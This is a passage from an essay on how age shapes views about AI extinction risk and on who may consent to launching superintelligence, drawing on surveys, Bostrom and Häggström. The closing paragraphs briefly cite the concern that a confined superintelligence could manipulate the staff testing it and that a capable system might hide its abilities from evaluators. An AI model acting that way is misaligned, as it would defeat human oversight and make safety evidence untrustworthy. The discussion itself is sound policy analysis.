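By contrast, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while concern among those over 65 hardly changed. Remaining life expectancy barely changed for any of these groups, so it can't explain shifts this large. News, experience with the tools and the job market are more plausible explanations. Because the age gap can nearly close in two years, it is also a poor guide to what old and young people will want when a launch approaches.

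### Fear of extinction

People's answers about the danger of extinction come closer to what self-interest predicts, which is that the young will worry more because they have more years to lose. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. About 60% of those under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65.

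But the same poll covered eight other ways humanity might end. Young people were also much more concerned about asteroids, alien invasion and climate change, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. They were more concerned about extinction in general, by 62% to 29%, and more of them thought it likely within a decade. A tendency among young people to expect the end of the world would explain most of these answers as well as the idea that people consider how many years they have left, but neither explains why all ages worry equally about nuclear war.

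Australians differ less by age. In October 2025, Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 adults by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and a quarter said yes. The share was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 32%, and lowest among those over 65, at 21%. Only 22% of the youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, said yes. If the answers depended on how many years people had left to live, the youngest should have been the most worried.

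Older people are therefore somewhat less afraid than younger people that AI will kill everyone, but at least as likely to say it is moving too fast. Fear of extinction can't be why most of them object to the pace. Pollsters who ask about the pace rarely ask why people hold their view, and most people probably think of chatbots, fake videos and job losses rather than superintelligence when they hear "AI".

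### How much risk people would accept for longer lives

A direct test would offer people cures or longer lives for a stated chance of extinction, then compare the answers by age. The nearest published example is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, an Australian survey of 933 people. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

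Noetel gives no results by age, and no published survey appears to show how much extinction risk people of different ages would accept in exchange for longer life.

Survey respondents accept far less risk than the models justify. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, 20 extra years justify a risk of up to 33% for someone who has 40 years left and counts every year equally. A 3% discount rate lowers that to about 15%. Someone who otherwise followed the model would refuse a 1% risk only if they valued humanity's survival more than 30 times as much as their own extended life. Some people may care that much. Others may object to anyone imposing such a risk, or may not believe the offer.

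In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support postponing advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If a successful launch brought very long lives, the delay would be good for the young and bad for the old. At world death rates, it would raise a 20-year-old's chance of living to the launch and surviving it from 95% to about 98%, but lower a 60-year-old's from 95% to 85% and an 80-year-old's from 95% to 37%. Australians live longer than average, so for them the delay would start to lower this chance somewhere in their fifties.

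This limits how strongly age could have shaped the answers. A little over a third of Australian adults are 55 or older. Even if everyone who did not support the delay was in that group, nearly half of the group would still have supported it. A majority of respondents would back even a 50-year delay, though most of today's adults would be dead by the end of it. Either many people are willing to give up a chance of a much longer life for the sake of others, or they don't think advanced AI would give them that chance. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the question on delay, as Noetel describes it, offered a lower risk of catastrophe and didn't mention that cures might come later as a result.

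### Risk-taking and the value of life at different ages

Older people may also be more cautious in general. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Attitudes across the Life Course*, used repeated yearly surveys of the same people in Germany and the Netherlands. To separate the effect of age from that of birth cohort, they replaced the calendar year with measures of conditions that changed from year to year, such as the economy. They found that willingness to take risks falls steadily from early adulthood until about 65, then levels off somewhat.

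This could help explain why old people don't ask for faster AI, but it doesn't show that they would be right to want a delay. An 80-year-old who waits also takes a risk, since more than half of 80-year-olds die within ten years. Someone who generally dislikes risk may see an AI launch as the gamble and waiting as the safe choice, even though waiting may be more dangerous for them.

Another kind of evidence is how much people will pay to reduce their own chance of dying. If they valued every remaining year equally, a 75-year-old would pay only about a third as much as a 40-year-old for the same reduction. In *Does the Value of a Statistical Life Vary with Age and Health Status?* (2004), Alberini, Cropper and colleagues asked people aged 40 to 75 in Canada and the United States what they would pay. They found only weak evidence that the amount falls with age, and only after 70. People with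 heart disease, lung disease or cancer were willing to pay at least as much as healthy people.

*Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2008) finds a different curve by comparing the extra pay that American workers of different ages receive for facing a higher risk of death. The value they place on their lives, as implied by that pay, rises until the mid-forties and then falls, though less steeply once the analysis allows for differences between birth cohorts. The data stop at age 62, before the ages at which the case for an early launch becomes strong.

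Old and sick people therefore seem to value their remaining years more than a simple count of years implies, as the hospital patients in Bostrom's 1998 example did. This makes them less willing to risk those years on an AI launch, though it doesn't make waiting any safer for them.

### Who wants a much longer life

Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey (2021), in *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, asked 911 American adults whether they would take a treatment that stopped ageing. The young and the old were about equally willing, and in every age group more people would refuse it than accept it. The oldest group had only 46 respondents, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them and younger people. But it gives no support to the idea that people want life extension more as they get closer to death.

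People respond much more enthusiastically to other wordings. The LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes questions that an amateur pollster asked samples of a few hundred Americans through a commercial service. In one, 66% said they would choose to live forever if they had perfect health and youth and could change their minds later, while 14% said they would not. Only 27% said they would want cryonic preservation, even if doctors could revive them a few decades later to live forever. The post doesn't break down the answers by age, and its figures are only suggestive because the samples are small and the polling company is unnamed.

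Readers of the post disagreed about what such answers mean. One suspected that some people say no to anything they consider impossible, whether or not they would like it. The same problem affects the Australian question about a 1% risk, since a person who doesn't believe in the 20 extra years sees no benefit to weigh against the catastrophe.

The amateur polls also asked whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. Only 6% thought so and 75% thought it a bad idea, though most people in the earlier poll had wanted to live forever. Respondents may think the danger too great, or they may never have connected superintelligent AI with living forever. In mid-2025 only 25% of respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and 35% thought so when the pollster asked again some months later.

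## Who may decide to take the risk

A patient decides whether to have a risky operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this gives one non-expert a veto, even when many experts disagree. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, and nobody can consent on behalf of humanity.

A small group has already made a decision of this kind. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though in their written report they still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead without anyone asking the rest of the world.

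### The case for majority consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, and they refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has, because far more lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the company has asked almost none of the people it may kill.

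Five minutes is a trivial benefit, so the example has little bearing on people who are dying. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side of the bridge, the others might well agree to jump, but the driver would still have to ask them.

Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not require informed consent in the medical sense, which would give each person a veto, because with eight billion vetoes no project that affected many people could go ahead. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and paternalistic to assume that people who reject the gamble must be confused about what they really want.

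Even if the planners were right about what is good for people, they would still need the authority to act on it. The philosopher David Estlund, cited in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone the right to rule.

Häggström does not say how large a solid majority must be, and the share of adults who must agree depends on how we count children. About 2.4 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people are under 18. If only adults can consent, a bare majority of the whole population would require the consent of about 70% of adults, and two-thirds of the population would require about 94%.

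What people consent to also matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not, so voters would need to know the total risk.

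### Objections to a consent rule

A consent rule lets the world wait without anybody's permission, even though people die in the meantime. But medicine has the same default. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient will certainly die without it. When a critic objected that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that his own analysis could inform that decision. He left open who ought to decide about AI, and expected that the actual process would not be the most legitimate one.

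Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking them, on the assumption that they would agree. This exception to the need for consent doesn't apply to the risks of AI development, since people can be asked.

A more serious objection is that a patient who refuses surgery affects mainly their own survival, but when a majority who can wait refuse a launch, they also deny treatment to people who can't wait and would accept the risk.

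Any rule for choosing a single launch date lets some people impose risks on others. If the old and the sick could insist on a launch, they would expose everyone else to the risk of catastrophe. A majority that chooses to wait can change its mind later, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe, but that doesn't help the people who die in the meantime. The case for requiring majority consent is therefore strongest when the risk is high and waiting would reduce it quickly. If the risk were 1% and safety work had stalled, many people would die while the majority kept refusing, and a launch would become very little safer.

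Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people impose risks on one another all the time. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a person with flu may infect a friend. Decker concludes that imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself, so the argument must depend on the numbers. Häggström would accept much of this, since he would not object to a risk of one in 10^30. But drivers benefit from other people's freedom to drive, the risk to each person is small, and legislatures can change the rules of the road. None of these conditions would hold for an AI launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

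The benefits of a launch may also be spread very unevenly. *The perpetual technological cage* argues that without a global consensus, everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence but not everyone would share the gains. This is a good reason to seek consent worldwide, not just in one country. A bare majority of American adults, for example, is only about 1.6% of the world's people.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

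The best-known public demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 133,000 people had signed it by April 2026, according to Rost.

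The Statement is stricter than Häggström's rule in one respect. If a majority of voters wanted to accept a 20% risk for the sake of longer lives, his rule would allow the launch, but the Statement would still forbid it until scientists agreed that it was safe. Its requirement of public buy-in is vaguer, because it doesn't say which public must agree or how to measure agreement. One signatory, writing for the defence institute RUSI, paraphrases the requirement as "widespread public consent", but buy-in can differ from consent, since an advertising campaign could produce it without informing anyone of the risk. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a discussion in which the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it build the technology.

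Supporters can also overstate how much consent they have measured. Although the institute had polled only Americans, its director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute did (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

Critics doubt that anyone could ever meet the conditions. One of Mowshowitz's readers asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever did. But neither fire nor the mobile phone had a serious chance of killing everyone, so they are poor guides to how much agreement a launch should need. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects in particular to waiting until superintelligence is proven safe, because he can't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He also fears the global authority needed to enforce it.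 Mowshowitz agrees that nobody can strictly prove a superintelligence safe, but he reads the Statement as requiring a very low risk, not zero risk. Kokotajlo thought the Statement included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

The wait could still be very long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to implement such a prohibition, potentially for decades, and acknowledges that this would mean forgoing beneficial AI. Few people who are now 80 would outlive such a long prohibition. A consent rule would be fairer to them if it required a new vote every few years, so that a refusal based on old evidence would not bind people indefinitely.

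Governments could also decide without asking voters directly. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). A minister dismissed the idea, arguing that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). Häggström would not count the government's electoral mandate as consent, because AI risk had not been a central issue in the election.

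### Children and future people

Children cannot vote, but they would live longest with the consequences of a launch, or lose the most years of ordinary life in a catastrophe. In medicine, a parent can consent to a dangerous operation for a child who needs it. But no responsible parent would agree to a 50% risk of death for a healthy ten-year-old if waiting ten years would cut the risk to 17%, since fewer than one child in a hundred dies between the ages of 10 and 20. A parent whose child has a fatal disease might reasonably accept the 50% risk now.

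Electorates in rich countries are also ageing. The median American is about 39, but the median American adult is about 48. If people voted only to live as long as possible, and the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the median adult would want to wait about 16 years before launch. If children could vote too, the median voter would want to wait about 20. Surveys so far give no sign that older people actually want faster AI, so the effect of excluding children could be smaller in practice, or even reversed.

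The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast votes for their children. This would reduce the share of American votes available to people over 65 from about 23% to 18%. No country uses the system in national elections, so there is no record of its effects. Parents might use the extra votes to support what they already wanted for themselves.

People not yet born cannot vote, and some countries have created public offices to represent them. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 that could comment on bills and ask for time to study them, but let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary appointed an independent commissioner in 2008, then made the post a deputy's job in the general ombudsman's office in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. The commissioner opposed a new motorway near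 Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, though it also cited the cost.

These offices may have improved some decisions, but none could stop a determined government. Advice may be enough for a decision that a later government can reconsider, such as building a road, but a representative of future people would need the power to delay an irreversible launch. Parliaments have been reluctant to let such offices keep even weak powers. A veto would also be hard to defend to people alive today, since someone who spoke only for future people could keep refusing long after a launch would benefit most of them.

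### What decision-makers have said about living longer

Everyone who might choose the pace of AI development has a personal stake in it, because everyone is mortal. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to give the decision to someone with no stake, but here everyone has one. A group that varies in age and health would at least avoid giving all the power to people with the same interests.

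Age is a poor guide to when a person wants superintelligence to arrive, since two people of the same age can prefer very different dates because they estimate the risk differently. Häggström, who gives his age as 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom notes that some people may want to speed up superintelligence for reasons unrelated to their lifespan, such as glory, profit or influence.

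A few leaders have spoken about living longer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud, and he had joined the waiting list of a company that hoped to preserve brains for uploading. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said in a 2022 interview that he would like to stay healthy for longer but did not fear death, and that very long lives would be bad for society because most people never change their minds. In September 2025, a live broadcast from Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger. Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century.

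None of these remarks shows that a wish to live longer has affected anyone's decisions about AI. Putin and Xi were talking about people in general and about transplants. Häggström suggests four other reasons why companies race ahead: they believe someone else will do it anyway, they believe their own company must get there first for humanity's sake, they are confident they can handle the danger, and they face commercial pressure. He admits he is speculating, but the companies' history partly supports the second reason. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI.

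### Compromises between people with different amounts of time

If a majority chooses to wait, it could do more for those who are likely to die first. The table shows a person's chance of living to the launch and surviving it under several policies. As before, the risk starts at 50%, people face American death rates, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The last row replaces that 10% rate with the earlier schedule, which has a burst of progress once the system exists.

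| Policy | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch after 3 years | 63% | 54% |
| Launch after 10 years | 82% | 36% |
| Launch after 10 years, medicine halves death rates immediately | 82% | 55% |
| Launch after 10 years, medicine halves death rates after 5 years | 82% | 47% |
| Launch when the risk reaches 15%, after about 11 years | 84% | 30% |
| Launch when the risk reaches 15%, after about 14 months | 85% | 80% |

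Faster medical research could remove much of the conflict. If medicine immediately halved death rates, a ten-year wait would be as good for the 80-year-old as a three-year wait is now, and the 20-year-old would keep the benefit of a safer launch. Several of the Statement's signatories favour this approach. Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants powerful AI tools for curing diseases but not autonomous machines smarter than people. However, halving the death rate at 80 would mean lowering it to that of people in their early seventies. The record of drug trials makes this very unlikely within a few years, and Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI could do it at all. Research is still worth paying for, because even a treatment that arrived halfway through the wait would recover more than half of what the 80-year-old loses by waiting.

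Early access to experimental treatment would help fewer people, but it has an important moral advantage, because an 80-year-old who takes an unproven drug risks only their own life and can consent to that. A 2018 American law already allows people with life-threatening illnesses to ask companies for drugs that have passed Phase I, though companies may refuse. About nine in ten of those drugs typically fail later, so most patients would gain nothing and some would die sooner. Patients who can get a drug this way may also be less willing to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, which could delay the treatment for everyone else. A fairly healthy 80-year-old would not qualify, because the law doesn't cover old age itself.

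A confined superintelligence might design much better drugs before a full launch. But Häggström points out that a company has to expose its own staff to a system to test it, and that a highly persuasive system could manipulate them. Once developers use such a system to treat patients, the risk may no longer be limited to the people who agreed to it.

A launch rule tied to safety evidence would let people consent in advance to a level of risk instead of a date. The last two rows of the table show that this rule works well for both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds if safety work progresses rapidly, but badly for 80-year-olds if it doesn't. People would also have to agree on the level of risk, and the best level is far higher for an 80-year-old than for a 20-year-old.

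The rule also needs trustworthy evidence of how risky a system is. Häggström argued in 2025 that existing tests could not provide it, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and a capable system might hide its abilities from its testers. He would require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Until they can, a public vote for a 15% limit would give little protection, because nobody could tell whether a system was within the limit.
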